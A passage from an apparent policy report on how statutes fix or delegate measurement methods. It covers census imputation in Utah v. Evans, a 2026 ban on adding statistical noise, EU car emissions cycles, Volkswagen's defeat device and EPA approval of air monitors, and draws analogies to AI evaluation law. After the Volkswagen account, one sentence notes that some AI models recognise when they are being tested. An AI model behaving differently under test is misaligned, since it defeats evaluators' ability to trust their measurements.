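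Breyer found three differences between sampling and imputation. A sampler plans from the start to collect data on only part of the population, while imputation estimates only what a full count has failed to supply. Sampling also depends on choosing a part that resembles the whole, usually at random, but nobody chooses which addresses will fail to answer. Finally, the purpose of sampling is to learn about the whole population, while the purpose of imputation is to complete individual records.

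He then turned to the statute's wording, "the statistical method known as 'sampling'". The quotation marks and the words "known as" suggested a technical term, which statisticians generally use for random selection. The history supported this reading, since the sampling Congress had in mind in 1957, the long questionnaire, was a way to save money. Imputation doesn't save money, because it begins only after the interviews have failed. The Bureau had long read the law as allowing imputation, and Congress had passed related laws without objecting.

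Utah proposed defining sampling more broadly, as any use of information about part of a population to infer something about the whole. Breyer replied that this came close to describing inference itself. A related argument of Utah's would also have treated it as sampling to use statistics to decide whether to ask a neighbor or a postal worker if a house is occupied.

Breyer read the Constitution's phrase "actual Enumeration" as requiring a count without prescribing its details. Census takers had relied on neighbors and landlords since 1800, and he thought this hearsay involved at least as much inference as imputation. But he limited the ruling to a case in which the Bureau had tried to reach every household, used inference for a tiny part of the population, had only a much less accurate alternative, and could not easily have manipulated the count. The Court left open whether the Bureau could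 use statistics instead of trying to reach people.

### Four justices with three different objections

Chief Justice William Rehnquist and Justices John Paul Stevens, David Souter and Ruth Bader Ginsburg joined Breyer's whole opinion. Rehnquist had voted against sampling in 1999, when he also doubted that the Constitution allows it, so his vote decided the case. The other four justices disagreed about why the majority was wrong, and only O'Connor wrote that imputation broke the ban on sampling.

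O'Connor started from a report in which the Bureau had told Congress that people ordinarily understand sampling as using information on part of a population to infer something about the whole. The report added that statisticians reserve the word for scientifically selected samples, but she cited textbooks that also recognize nonrandom samples. The donors were a selected part of the population, and the Bureau used them to estimate how many people it had failed to count. She saw no statistical reason why estimating 10% of households should be sampling and estimating 0.4% should not. She argued that if the Bureau's purpose decided the matter, the Bureau could sample freely by calling the procedure something else.

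O'Connor also defined sampling more narrowly than Utah did, as surveying a selected part of the population about some attribute and using the answers to estimate that attribute for the whole population. This addresses most of Breyer's worry about banning inference, since asking a postal worker about one apartment would not count as sampling under this definition.

Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Anthony Kennedy, objected on constitutional grounds, arguing that the framers knew officials could estimate a population and deliberately required an enumeration instead. He was most troubled by imputation at addresses the Bureau knew nothing about, because it might assign residents to homes that did not exist.

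Justice Antonin Scalia thought the Court had no power to hear the case. He reasoned that even if Utah won, the President would have to send Congress new figures, and no court could order him to do so. In his view, only the next census or a new statute could change a state's number of seats. The majority answered that officials would probably follow a definitive ruling, and that correcting the apportionment would be mechanical if the Court acted before the new members were elected. That answer mattered again when plaintiffs challenged the 2020 census.

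### The same arithmetic with and without random selection

Dwyer considered the ruling mistaken and, in the note's subtitle, called imputation "Sampling in Disguise". Cantwell, Hogan and Styles (2004) present the Bureau's side in *Imputation, Apportionment, and Statistical Methods in the U.S. Census*, where they describe the imputed totals as "statistically corrected counts". Hogan was not a neutral observer, since the majority relied heavily on his sworn statement. Utah had presented opposing experts in the lower court but did not rely on them in the Supreme Court, so all the expert evidence before the justices favored the government.

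The two methods can use identical arithmetic. Take the tract from the plan rejected in 1999, where interviewers would have visited a random 100 of the 200 homes that didn't respond. The Bureau would in effect have counted each visited home twice. Now suppose interviewers try all 200 but reach only 100. If each of those serves as a donor for one unresolved home, the Bureau again counts it twice. In both cases:

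estimated population = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + w₁₀₀y₁₀₀

Here y is the number of people found at a home, and w is one plus the number of other homes that home stands in for. If every w is 2, a total count of 250 people gives an estimate of 500 under either method.

The two methods differ in how homes end up in the unvisited or unresolved half. A random draw makes the visited and unvisited homes differ only by chance, and the Bureau can calculate how much error chance is likely to cause. Homes that interviewers can't reach may differ systematically from those they can. They may have fewer residents, for example, or be more likely to be empty. Choosing a nearby donor helps only if unresolved homes resemble their neighbors in number of residents, and the completed records can't show whether they do.

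So Breyer drew a distinction that statisticians would recognize, but if both methods were used at the same scale, it would favor sampling, which the Court had banned. O'Connor made a similar point, writing that it made little sense to ban only the most accurate forms of sampling. The better defense of the ruling is that imputation covered few addresses and was used only after interviewing had failed, so it doesn't let the Bureau stop trying to interview people.

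O'Connor also doubted that this ruled out manipulation. The majority had allowed imputation without requiring it, so a Commerce Secretary could wait for the results before deciding whether to use it. In 2000 that decision would have determined whether Utah or North Carolina got the seat. Breyer replied that the Court could deal with such a case if one arose. Congress could have dealt with it in advance by requiring imputation and specifying how to choose donors.

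### Later techniques under an old name

Once a statute bans a method by name, courts have to decide which later techniques the name covers. Breyer relied on the technical meaning of "sampling" and on what Congress had in mind, while O'Connor looked at what the Bureau did with the data. Breyer's approach gives an agency room to adopt new methods but also leaves some room to evade the ban. O'Connor's approach makes evasion harder but can extend the ban to methods Congress never considered.

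Suppose the Bureau used tax records and the answers of responding homes to train a statistical model that predicts how many people live in homes that didn't respond. The model selects nobody at random and fills in individual records, so it looks like imputation under Breyer's test. O'Connor would probably call it sampling, because the Bureau would be using one group's household sizes to estimate another's. If the Bureau planned from the start to use the model and skip half the visits, Breyer might object too, even though the calculation would be the same.

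AI laws could produce similar disputes. If a statute barred developers from testing models on "synthetic data", a court might have to decide whether the term covers real conversations that a model has paraphrased. A standard that limited a test's error would avoid that question, but the court would have to judge the evidence about error. Such a standard for the census might have favored random sampling over hot-deck imputation, because the Bureau can estimate error from sampling more reliably than error from imputation.

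### The challenge to the 2020 census

In September 2025, the University of South Florida College Republicans, a county Young Republicans group and their presidents sued over the 2020 census. They objected to the Census Bureau's use of imputation for group quarters, or shared housing such as dormitories, prisons and nursing homes. These places were hard to count during the pandemic because campuses closed and care homes restricted access. WUSF (2025), a Florida public radio station, reported that the plaintiffs called imputation a form of sampling and that Terri Ann Lowenthal, a census consultant, rejected the comparison.

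The plaintiffs also challenged differential privacy, which adds random noise to published statistics but left the state totals unchanged. They defended both claims in *Plaintiffs' Response in Opposition to Intervenors' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). A retirees' organization and two students in campus housing joined the case to defend the count.

Breyer's argument about zeros is stronger for a dormitory than for a house. If officials know that hundreds of students lived in a building but have no usable count, recording zero leaves all of them out of the count. But a bad imputation can also cause a larger error for a large building than for a house, so Breyer's reasoning doesn't settle whether a particular procedure is accurate.

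The judges never reached that question. They dismissed the case in February 2026 because the plaintiffs had four years to sue, starting no later than August 2021, and had missed the deadline. Two weeks later the plaintiffs, who by then included Representative Byron Donalds of Florida, filed a new complaint. They challenged the Bureau's "statistical methods" more broadly and focused on whole-person imputation, in which the Bureau fills in every characteristic of a person's record. The 2020 count included 10.9 million such records, or 3.4% of the total. That figure isn't comparable with the 1.2 million people added in 2000, because it also includes people whom the Bureau had counted but knew nothing else about.

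The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida also rejected the new complaint in its *Opinion & Order* (2026) of July 7. The plaintiffs said that imputation had deprived Florida of a House seat, but according to their own sources, the whole-person imputation rate was higher in Florida (3.6%) than nationally (3.4%). Deleting all imputed records nationwide would therefore cut Florida's share of the national count by about 0.2%. The plaintiffs also cited at length a Bureau report on filling in characteristics such as age and race, which doesn't change the population total.

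The judges also did not think they could provide a remedy. The plaintiffs wanted the Bureau to contact 18.8 million people it had allegedly not counted directly in 2020. In *Utah v. Evans*, the Court could still have corrected the apportionment before the first election under it. By 2026, however, 44 states had redrawn their congressional districts and voters had elected the House twice. The judges ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the legal right to bring the case, and had sued too late in any event, so they dismissed the case permanently.

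The plaintiffs appealed directly to the Supreme Court. In its *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm*, the Trump administration's Department of Justice cites *Utah v. Evans* to defend imputation and asks the justices to uphold the dismissal. The Supreme Court's docket, *No. 26-205* (2026), lists the appeal for the justices' conference of November 13 and showed no ruling as of late November. The government frames the appeal as a dispute over standing and timeliness, and the plaintiffs' *Jurisdictional Statement* (2026) asks whether they had six years to sue instead of four. The justices could answer both questions without deciding whether any of the 2020 imputation was sampling.

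## The 2026 order against adding noise to census data

Federal law sets a standard for protecting people's census answers but doesn't prescribe a method. Title 13 of the US Code forbids the Census Bureau to publish anything from which a reader could identify the data of a particular person or business, and an official who breaks the rule can go to prison for up to five years. The law doesn't specify how small the risk of identification has to be. For decades the Bureau chose the techniques for meeting the standard. On June 4, 2026, its parent department banned noise infusion, a family of techniques that make small random changes to statistics so that nobody can identify individuals.

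### Rebuilding records from published tables

Even without names, harmless-looking statistics can reveal individuals when someone combines them. Suppose the Bureau published three averages for a block with one male and two female residents: a mean age of 40, a median age of 30, and a mean age of 20 for the two females. The three ages add up to 120 and the females' ages to 40, so the male is 80. Since the median is 30, one female is 30 and the other is 10. Anyone with a marketing list that shows an 80-year-old man at an address on that block can attach a name to his record, and perhaps learn from other tables how he described his race.

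A reconstruction attack uses computers to search for individual records that fit the published tables. The Census Bureau tried one on its own 2010 census. Of the 309 million records it rebuilt, 46% exactly matched a confidential record on block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. By linking the rebuilt records to commercial lists, the Bureau correctly named about 52 million people, or 17% of the population.

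Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper of the University of Minnesota objected in 2022 that many of the matches could have arisen by chance, and that an outsider could not tell which were correct. *Differential Privacy*, an explainer from the Connecticut data organization CTData, treats the danger as theoretical because nobody has yet identified people this way.

### Swapping and differential privacy

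From 1990 to 2010, the Bureau relied heavily on data swapping. It picked some households, favoring those that stood out, and exchanged their records with those of similar households elsewhere. If the only Korean family on a block is swapped on paper with a white family of the same size in the next town, the block's population stays correct, but a reader can't tell that a Korean family lives there. The Bureau kept the share of swapped households secret, so outsiders couldn't work out how much error swapping added.

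For 2020 the Bureau switched to differential privacy, which limits how much any published figure can depend on one person. A simple version adds a random whole number k to each count, and the chance of drawing a given k is proportional to e^(−ε|k|), where ε (epsilon) is the privacy parameter. The average error is roughly 1/ε, so about two people if ε is 0.5 and ten if it is 0.1.

One more or one fewer resident moves the true count by one, which changes the probability of any published figure by a factor of at most e^ε:

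P(figure if the person is included) ≤ e^ε × P(figure if the person is left out)

The same holds with the two sides reversed. At ε = 0.5, the factor is 1.65. An attacker who starts out 50% sure that a certain man is in the table can end up at most 62% sure, even if the attacker knows every other resident. But the epsilons of different tables about the same people add up. Ten such tables have a combined ε of 5, which raises the limit to 99%.

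The Bureau set ε at 17.14 for the data on people in the 2020 redistricting file, after users complained that trial versions with lower values were too inaccurate. At that value the formal guarantee is close to worthless (the factor is about 28 million), although a real attacker would usually learn much less than the worst case allows. According to the Tax Policy Center's *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, the method still let the Bureau publish more detailed tables than swapping did, and report more openly how the protection affected their quality.

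### One village under noise and under coarsening

The older alternatives reduce detail. Coarsening means rounding figures, merging categories or giving ranges, and suppression means leaving cells blank. Take an invented village of 76 people, with noise at ε = 0.5:

| Age | True count | With noise | Rounded to nearest 10 | Merged | Counts below 5 suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 17 (ages 0–17) | blank |
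| 5–17 | 14 | 13 | 10 | in the 17 | 14 |
| 18–64 | 41 | 44 | 40 | 41 | 41 |
| 65–84 | 17 | 15 | 20 | 18 (ages 65+) | 17 |
| 85+ | 1 | 2 | 0 | in the 18 | blank |
| Total | 76 | 79 | 80 | 76 | 76 |

Noise keeps all five age groups but makes each count slightly wrong. Someone planning a preschool sees five small children instead of three, a large error for that purpose. Noise would also make the count of one person over 85 negative nearly a quarter of the time. In 2020 the Bureau adjusted its noisy figures to remove negative numbers and make the tables add up, but the results still included blocks with children and no adults.

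Rounding to the nearest ten also distorts counts, by 2.5 people on average. That is slightly more than this noise does, and the errors may not cancel when counts are added. If a hundred villages have three preschoolers each, their rounded counts add up to zero, while their noisy counts add up to 300, typically give or take about 28. Rounding also doesn't always protect people. An attacker who knows four people in an age group and wonders whether a fifth is in it will see 0 if he isn't and 10 if he is.

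Merging keeps every published figure exact, but the preschool planner no longer has a figure to use. Suppression also keeps the remaining figures exact, but a reader can subtract the visible cells, which add up to 72, from the total of 76 and learn that the two blanks add up to four. If only one cell were blank, the same subtraction would reveal its value, so agencies often have to hide a harmless cell to protect a sensitive one.

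In Kansas, 33 counties have fewer than 4,000 residents. *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products" (DAO 216-26)* (2026), from the Association of Public Data Users, warns that schools in such places may get children's ages only in five- or ten-year groups, although they plan by single years of age.

### What the order bans

The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), also called Department Administrative Order 216-26, covers all statistical products that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis release. It makes coarsening the preferred method and allows suppression only as a last resort, when coarsening would be illegal or would largely defeat a product's accuracy or usefulness. It prohibits noise infusion. Statutes override the order where they conflict with it, so Title 13 still applies.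 If the Census Bureau can't make a table safe by coarsening, it must withhold figures.

The order defines noise infusion as "adding random values, or noise, to certain entries" of a dataset. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* says the ban also covers swapping and synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones). Neither fits the definition very well, and standards the Bureau was using by 2012 list swapping, synthetic data and noise infusion as separate techniques.

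*How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026) summarizes further details that officials gave at a statisticians' conference on August 2. They said probabilistic rounding remains legal because it leaves the underlying records intact. But this method might turn a count of 7 into 5 with a probability of 60% and into 10 with a probability of 40%, which amounts to adding a random number. Adding noise to a finished table also leaves the underlying records intact. The Supreme Court had to decide in 2002 whether imputation was a kind of sampling, and the Bureau's leaders have similarly had to decide what counts as adding noise, but without a court.

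Under the ban, Bureau employees can still use noise in a working paper or a conference talk if they add a disclaimer that the views are their own.

### The effects up to December 2026

The order applies only to new releases. The Bureau left the 2020 census tables unchanged, and it can keep using internal files that already contain noise as long as it adds no more. Jarosz and colleagues report that products that had passed a confidentiality review before June 4 are being handled case by case. Statistics on jobs and employers keep their noise for now where agreements with 12 states require it. Most of the Bureau's economic indicators already relied on suppression, so they hardly change.

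The American Community Survey, a large yearly survey on subjects such as income, housing and education, was harder to adapt. On August 4 the Census Bureau (2026) announced that it had no release date for the 2025 one-year estimates because it was still looking for methods that complied with the order. The estimates came out on October 29, seven weeks later in the year than the previous edition. CTData described them as the survey's first release under the new policy (Census State Data Centers, 2026). The order did not raise the minimum population a place needs to appear, which stayed at 65,000 for the main estimates and 20,000 for a shorter set (Census Bureau, 2026).

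Smaller places depend on the five-year estimates, which pool five years of answers. On December 4 the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working toward publishing the 2021–2025 edition in January 2027. These estimates typically appear in December, but the previous edition was also scheduled for January, so the date alone is not evidence that the order caused a delay. Four of the five years of data in the new edition were protected in the old way. The 2025–2029 edition will be the first entirely free of added noise.

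*Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart, 2026) reports that the Bureau's leaders told the August conference they weren't discontinuing any data products. But Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026) reports that the same officials conceded the ban would limit what they could publish. They had not yet chosen a replacement for the noise in County Business Patterns, which counts businesses and their employees by area.

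The 2030 census will probably lose the most, since the Bureau had planned it around adding noise. The Bureau intends to publish trial data in mid-2027. Officials noted that the last redistricting file without noise dates from 1980. That file had less detail on race, no count of voting-age people, and figures for individual blocks in only some areas. Mapmakers now use all three to draw districts and to check whether minority voters can elect candidates they prefer. According to Jarosz and colleagues, leaked planning documents also cite the order as grounds for dropping race and ethnicity from the census form, though nothing in the order's text requires this.

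### Alabama's lawsuit and the case for undistorted numbers

The Commerce Department's main reason for the ban is public confidence. In NPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), a department spokesperson said that indiscriminate noise had "undermined confidence in the department's products and cast doubt on their integrity". NPR asked for examples and got no reply. At the August conference, Bureau officials also said that noise changes statistics in ways that are hard to explain to users, and that the White House budget office had repeatedly raised concerns about it.

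Long before the order, many users of census data, including demographers and local officials, had objected that the 2020 method could make figures for small towns and blocks too unreliable to use, and that the Bureau was giving up accuracy to prevent an attack nobody had carried out. A mayor whose town has 76 residents can reasonably resent an official table that gives it 79. Rounding the figure to 80 is even less accurate, but everyone can see that 80 is a round number.

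Alabama, one of its congressmen and two residents took the complaint to court in March 2021. In *Alabama v. Department of Commerce*, they argued that the law entitles states to the actual population counts for redistricting and that deliberately altered figures don't qualify. The Bureau added no noise to the state totals, so the dispute was about the counts for places within Alabama. The plaintiffs also challenged the Bureau's decision to deliver the redistricting data months late because of the pandemic.

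A three-judge federal court ruled against them that June. The Bureau had not yet published the final data, and the judges considered the predicted harm to voters too speculative to support a suit. Alabama dropped the case in September, a few weeks after the data came out, so the judges never decided whether adding noise is lawful. The later Florida suit over the 2020 census also challenged differential privacy, but it failed on other grounds. The order signed in 2026 gave opponents of noise what they had failed to get in court.

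### The statistical associations' objections

Five organizations of researchers and data users, including the Population Association of America, quickly issued a joint statement against the order, which appears in *Big news on disclosure avoidance* (2026), a discussion on a forum for users of federal data. The American Statistical Association later signed a letter in which The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, blamed the order for the survey delay and urged the department to resolve it.

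They mainly argue that the department can't remove the trade-off by banning one way of handling it. An agency can give up some accuracy, some detail or some confidentiality. Without noise, it can still choose among the three, but it has fewer options, and APDU expects less privacy, less usable data or both. The privacy researcher Desfontaines makes the same point in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*. APDU adds that even some critics of the 2020 method have serious concerns about the order, which suggests that the opposition comes from more than professional loyalty to differential privacy.

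The objections to the process are at least as strong. The order took effect immediately, without public comment. *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026), from the Georgetown Center for Children and Families, calls this override of a statistical agency's expertise unprecedented as far as its researchers know. According to Brookings' *What's the noise?*, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked whether the department had enough technical evidence and had consulted experts. At the August conference, officials offered anecdotes about lost trust but no systematic research.

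Their answer on principle was that the balance among accuracy, detail and confidentiality is a policy question. At least three members of the audience accepted that accuracy can be a policy priority but replied that the choice of technique is a technical matter. The Data Foundation's *Department of Commerce's Order on Disclosure Avoidance* favors a clear line between the two kinds of decision, but warns that technical work can also contain hidden policy choices. For example, the choice of ε, which looks like a technical setting, determines how much accuracy the public gives up for privacy.

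The department could have made that choice openly without banning any method. It could have ordered a higher ε, or set a maximum error for the population of any town and let the Bureau choose how to meet it. If noise could not meet that limit, the Bureau would have had to abandon it. The ban excludes noise even where it would produce a more accurate table than rounding, which is odd for an order whose stated priority is accuracy.

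### Who picks the method when the statute doesn't

Title 13 did little to protect the Bureau's choice of method because it sets a standard only for confidentiality. It doesn't require a minimum level of detail or accuracy for small areas, so the Bureau can comply by publishing less. If Congress had also required, for example, population counts by age for every county, accurate to within a stated error, the Secretary could have banned noise only if other methods met both requirements.

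The statute also does not reserve the choice of method to statisticians. When the Supreme Court upheld the refusal to adjust the 1990 census, it treated the decision as the Secretary's to make, regardless of the Bureau director's view. An AI law that required tests to detect a stated danger but left the methods to a cabinet department would likewise not reserve the choice to evaluators. A secretary could, for example, prohibit tests with a model's safeguards switched off, and evaluators would have to use the remaining methods.

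Congress tried to ban census sampling in 1997, but the president vetoed the bill after a public fight in which both sides had to defend their positions. The noise ban was an internal department order, so it didn't need a vote, a hearing, or the comment period that a regulation would require. That speed would be useful if a method turned out to be dangerous, but the department hasn't pointed to an emergency that required it here. Elected officials hadn't voted for differential privacy either, but the Bureau had at least published trial data and changed its settings in response to complaints.

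A new administration could revoke the order as quickly as this one issued it, but it would take office in January 2029, fifteen months before census day. By then the Bureau would have spent more than two and a half years preparing a census without added noise.

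## Pollution tests: a fixed driving cycle and a replaceable reference method

Pollution law, unlike Title 13's rule on census confidentiality, usually sets numerical standards, such as grams of carbon dioxide per kilometer or micrograms of fine particles per cubic meter of air, so checking compliance requires measurement. The European Union long prescribed a single laboratory procedure for cars. The United States names a reference method for outdoor air and lets companies sell substitutes whose results agree with it closely enough.

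### Twenty minutes on rollers

The EU set mandatory CO2 targets for new cars in 2009 and checked them with the New European Driving Cycle, which regulators had last amended in the 1990s. A driver followed a set schedule of speeds on laboratory rollers for 20 minutes, according to Auto Express' *Real world and official fuel economy gap grows*. The schedule covered about 11 kilometers at an average of 34 km/h, with gentle acceleration and long stops. Because every laboratory followed the same schedule, regulators could compare cars from different companies.

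Manufacturers had many legal ways to do well on this test. The car stood still for about a quarter of the time, so a system that switches off the engine at red lights saved more fuel in the laboratory than on a motorway. Technicians could start with a full battery, so the engine didn't have to charge it. They could also leave off heavy optional extras and drive at the lower edge of the permitted speed band. The manufacturer could then declare a CO2 figure up to 4% below the measured one.

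Tietge, Díaz and colleagues (2019), in *From Laboratory to Road*, compared the official figures with fuel records from about 1.3 million cars in eight countries. They calculated the gap as:

gap = (road emissions − official emissions) / official emissions

The gap between official and on-road emissions rose from about 8% for cars from 2001 to 39% for cars from 2017. Over the same period, average official emissions fell from 170 to 119 grams per kilometer. Adding the gap to those figures gives on-road emissions of roughly 184 and 165 grams, so emissions fell by 30% in the laboratory but only about 10% on the road.

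Many of the records came from drivers who chose to log their fuel and may not be typical. Tietge and colleagues argue that this bias stays about the same from year to year, so it can't explain the rise. An earlier study in their series also found that the gap jumped when manufacturers redesigned a model, which suggests that engineers were fitting new cars to the test. The International Council on Clean Transportation, the research group that publishes the series, also compared major car markets and found that the gap had grown faster in the EU than in the United States or Japan (ICCT, 2017).

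Some of the gap had innocent causes. The review *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions from passenger cars in Europe* puts the whole gap at about 40% for 2015 and the contribution of margins in the certification procedure at 10 to 20%. Driving style, traffic, hills, wind and rain also matter. But Europe's hills and weather were presumably about the same in 2001 as in 2015, so these factors explain why a gap existed better than why it grew.

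### How Volkswagen's software recognized the test

Volkswagen went well beyond the legal margins. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* describes software in the company's diesel cars that detected an emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. The software tracked the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running, and the air pressure. In a laboratory test, the car runs on rollers at the speeds set by the official schedule, and nobody turns the steering wheel.

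When the readings matched a test, the engine's computer used settings that kept nitrogen oxides within the legal limit. On the road it used other settings, under which the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit of 0.07 grams per mile, or about 2.8 grams. Volkswagen had sold roughly 482,000 of these cars in the United States (Electronic Design, *EPA alleges carmaker used software to circumvent emissions testing*) and 11 million worldwide (Van Overstraeten, 2024, *EU Auditors Say Real CO2 Emissions From Most Cars Have Not Fallen*).

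Researchers exposed the fraud by using a different method. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* recounts that a West Virginia University team working with the ICCT measured high emissions from Volkswagen diesels in use and published its analysis in 2014. Federal and California regulators demanded an explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that the cars had a second group of settings meant to run only during certification tests.

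American law supplements the fixed test with a ban on "defeat devices", which regulations define as anything that weakens a car's emission controls in conditions drivers can reasonably expect to meet, with exceptions such as protecting the engine from damage. Volkswagen therefore couldn't defend itself by pointing out that its cars had passed the test. But the affected cars went back to the 2009 model year, so the ban had little effect for years, until somebody measured emissions outside the laboratory. Some AI models can also recognize a test, without being programmed to.

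### A new cycle, road tests and fuel meters

The EU replaced its old cycle with another fixed one, the Worldwide Harmonized Light Vehicles Test Procedure, which became mandatory for new models in September 2017. The new test lasts longer, covers more distance at higher speeds and accounts for optional extras, according to The Irish Times' *EU could be preparing tougher car emissions rules* (2024).

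The EU also added checks outside the laboratory. It has required on-road tests of nitrogen oxides since 2016, according to ICCT (2016). National authorities must test cars already in use to verify their official CO2 figures, according to a European Commission report on this testing. Since 2021, new cars with combustion engines have carried devices that record their fuel use and distance driven. The European Environment Agency publishes the results, and its latest dataset covers 9.9 million cars and vans.

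For ordinary cars, the new cycle is much more realistic than the old one. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values*, used German drivers' fuel logs to estimate the gap between official and real-world values. It was about 37% for cars registered in 2016, under the old cycle, but only 11–12% for cars registered between 2021 and 2023. The fuel meters, which also cover company cars, show a gap of 18% for 2021 and 19% for 2023. In 2016 the ICCT expected a gap of about 30% by 2020 even with the new cycle.

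Calculating the gap from meter readings also requires a method. Díaz and colleagues get a gap of 19% for 2023 when they weight the cars by how many of each model were sold, and about 23% when they don't.

Plug-in hybrids do far worse, because their official figure depends on an assumption about how often people charge them:

official CO2 = u × (CO2 in battery mode) + (1 − u) × (CO2 in engine mode)

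Here u, the utility factor, is the assumed share of distance driven in battery mode. Suppose a car emits nothing in battery mode and 160 grams per kilometer in engine mode. With u at 0.85, its official figure is 24 grams per kilometer. If its owner rarely charges it and drives only a quarter of the distance in battery mode, it actually emits 120.

Transport & Environment's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* reports that plug-in hybrids registered in 2024 emitted 145 grams per kilometer on the road, against 24 in the official test. Conventional cars emitted 169 on the road. Transport & Environment campaigns for stricter rules, but the numbers come from European Environment Agency data on about 220,000 of these hybrids.

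The EU had planned to lower the assumed electric share on November 29, 2026. The day before, the Commission proposed keeping the old values until 2030 for hybrids with an electric range of at least 80 kilometers, according to *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Tuoi Tre News. The Commission said the freeze would give manufacturers time to invest in better hybrids and would reward longer electric ranges. Germany's car industry association welcomed the proposal. The member states and the European Parliament can still object.

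This lock-in exists even though the EU collected the data that show the assumption is wrong and had already scheduled a correction. A lower utility factor would raise the official emissions of many hybrids, so manufacturers would have to sell more electric cars to meet the same CO2 targets. Once an industry has planned around a method, correcting it can be as contentious as tightening the limit.

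### A reference method for fine particles

American air-quality rules make it easier to replace an instrument. In the reference method for fine particles, called PM2.5 because they measure roughly 2.5 micrometers or less across, a pump draws air for 24 hours through an inlet that removes larger particles and then through a filter. A laboratory weighs the filter before and afterward. If 24 cubic meters of air leave 288 micrograms on the filter, the concentration is 12 micrograms per cubic meter.

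The filter is accurate but slow, and gives only one number a day. An automatic analyzer can report every hour. Part 53 of title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which appears online as eCFR's *Ambient Air Monitoring Reference and Equivalent Methods*, sets out how a company can get such an instrument approved as an equivalent method:

1. The company tests the instrument and sends the EPA the data, along with a detailed description, an operating manual and a plan for ensuring that the instruments it sells perform like the one it tested. The EPA can demand an instrument and test it too.
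2. The EPA has 120 days to approve the application, reject it with reasons, or ask for more information or tests. If it asks for more, the 120 days start again when the material arrives.
3. If the EPA approves the instrument, it publishes the decision in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Only then can the company market it as an equivalent method.
4. The company can't sell a modified version under the same approval until the EPA agrees. If an instrument turns out not to meet the rules, the EPA can cancel its approval, after giving the company 60 days to show that it complies or fix the problem.

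A company whose application fails can ask the EPA to repeat any test that influenced the decision. The EPA can also test instruments on its own initiative and replace an outdated reference method, and none of these steps requires amending a statute.

### Comparing an instrument with the reference

The company runs the candidate instrument beside reference samplers at several field sites, as EPA's *Test procedure for Class II and Class III methods* describes. An hourly PM2.5 analyzer needs four sites, according to CustomsMobile's *Table C-4 to Subpart C of Part 53*. For each site, the tester fits a straight line to the paired readings:

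candidate reading = a + b × reference reading

For an hourly analyzer, the slope b must lie between 0.90 and 1.10, and the intercept a must lie within about 2 micrograms of zero. The limit on the intercept is tighter when the intercept would add to an error in the slope, so with a slope of 1.10 it can be at most about 0.5. The readings must also rise and fall together, and FindLaw's *Table C–4 to Subpart C of Part 53* gives a minimum correlation of 0.93 to 0.95, depending on how much the pollution varied during the test.

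Here are two invented instruments over five days (a real test takes longer), in micrograms per cubic meter:

| | Reference | Instrument A | Instrument B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Day 2 | 8.0 | 9.4 | 9.5 |
| Day 3 | 12.0 | 13.0 | 14.5 |
| Day 4 | 16.0 | 17.6 | 19.1 |
| Day 5 | 20.0 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Slope | | 1.005 | 1.195 |
| Intercept | | 1.14 | 0.06 |
| Correlation | | 0.999 | 0.9999 |

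Instrument A meets the limits. Instrument B's readings rise and fall with the reference even more closely, but they are about 20% too high, so it fails. Its manufacturer could recalibrate it and apply again. The EPA only has to compare the numbers, so it doesn't need to decide whether lasers are better than filters.

The tolerances are wide enough to matter, though. An instrument with a slope of 1 would pass with an intercept of either +1.8 or −1.8. Where the reference method measures 9.0, the first instrument would read 10.8 and the second 7.2. In 2024 the EPA adopted an annual limit of 9, so a county's compliance could depend on which approved instrument it bought. Approved instruments can also drift away from the reference method in use. Also in 2024, the EPA corrected past readings from the Teledyne T640, a widely used analyzer, because they had been higher than the filter readings. The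 EPA could make this correction because some sites still ran filters alongside the analyzer.

### The 1973 cement case

For factory chimneys, the EPA prescribes a test for each kind of plant but can approve departures from it. Its general rules for new plants allow it to accept a reference method with minor changes, an equivalent method, or, for a particular plant, an alternative method whose results are good enough to show whether that plant complies. The power to accept alternative methods is more flexible than Part 53 and relies more on officials' judgment.

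That judgment can affect how strict the limit is. In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), cement makers challenged the EPA's limits for new plants, including a maximum of 0.30 pounds of dust per ton of raw material fed to the kiln. A federal appeals court in Washington sent the limits back to the agency, partly because it had not disclosed the details of its tests in time for companies to comment on them. The judges also said that if an agency uses one technique to work out what limit plants can achieve and prescribes a significantly different one for checking compliance, the limit's validity is in serious doubt.

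Whether a kiln meets an emission limit can depend on the test method. Kiln exhaust contains solid dust and vapors that turn into particles as they cool. One method weighs only what a heated filter catches, while another also weighs what condenses in chilled flasks behind the filter. Suppose a kiln leaves 0.25 pounds per ton on the filter and 0.10 in the flasks. It passes the 0.30 limit under the first method but fails under the second, with a total of 0.35. The EPA included the flasks when it proposed its test in 1971 but dropped them from the final version.

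The EU faced the same problem when it changed driving cycles. If a manufacturer's cars averaged 100 grams on the old cycle and 120 on the new one, keeping the old target would have made it much stricter. For 2021 the EU therefore converted each manufacturer's target:

new target = old target × (new-cycle average in 2020 / old-cycle average in 2020)

A manufacturer with an old target of 95 grams would get a new one of 114. This kept the strictness roughly constant, but it gave manufacturers a reason to report high new-cycle figures in 2020, since a higher figure would loosen the later target. An AI law that allowed better tests would need a similar way to convert its thresholds, and developers would have the same kind of incentive to influence the conversion.

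### The 1997 credible evidence rule

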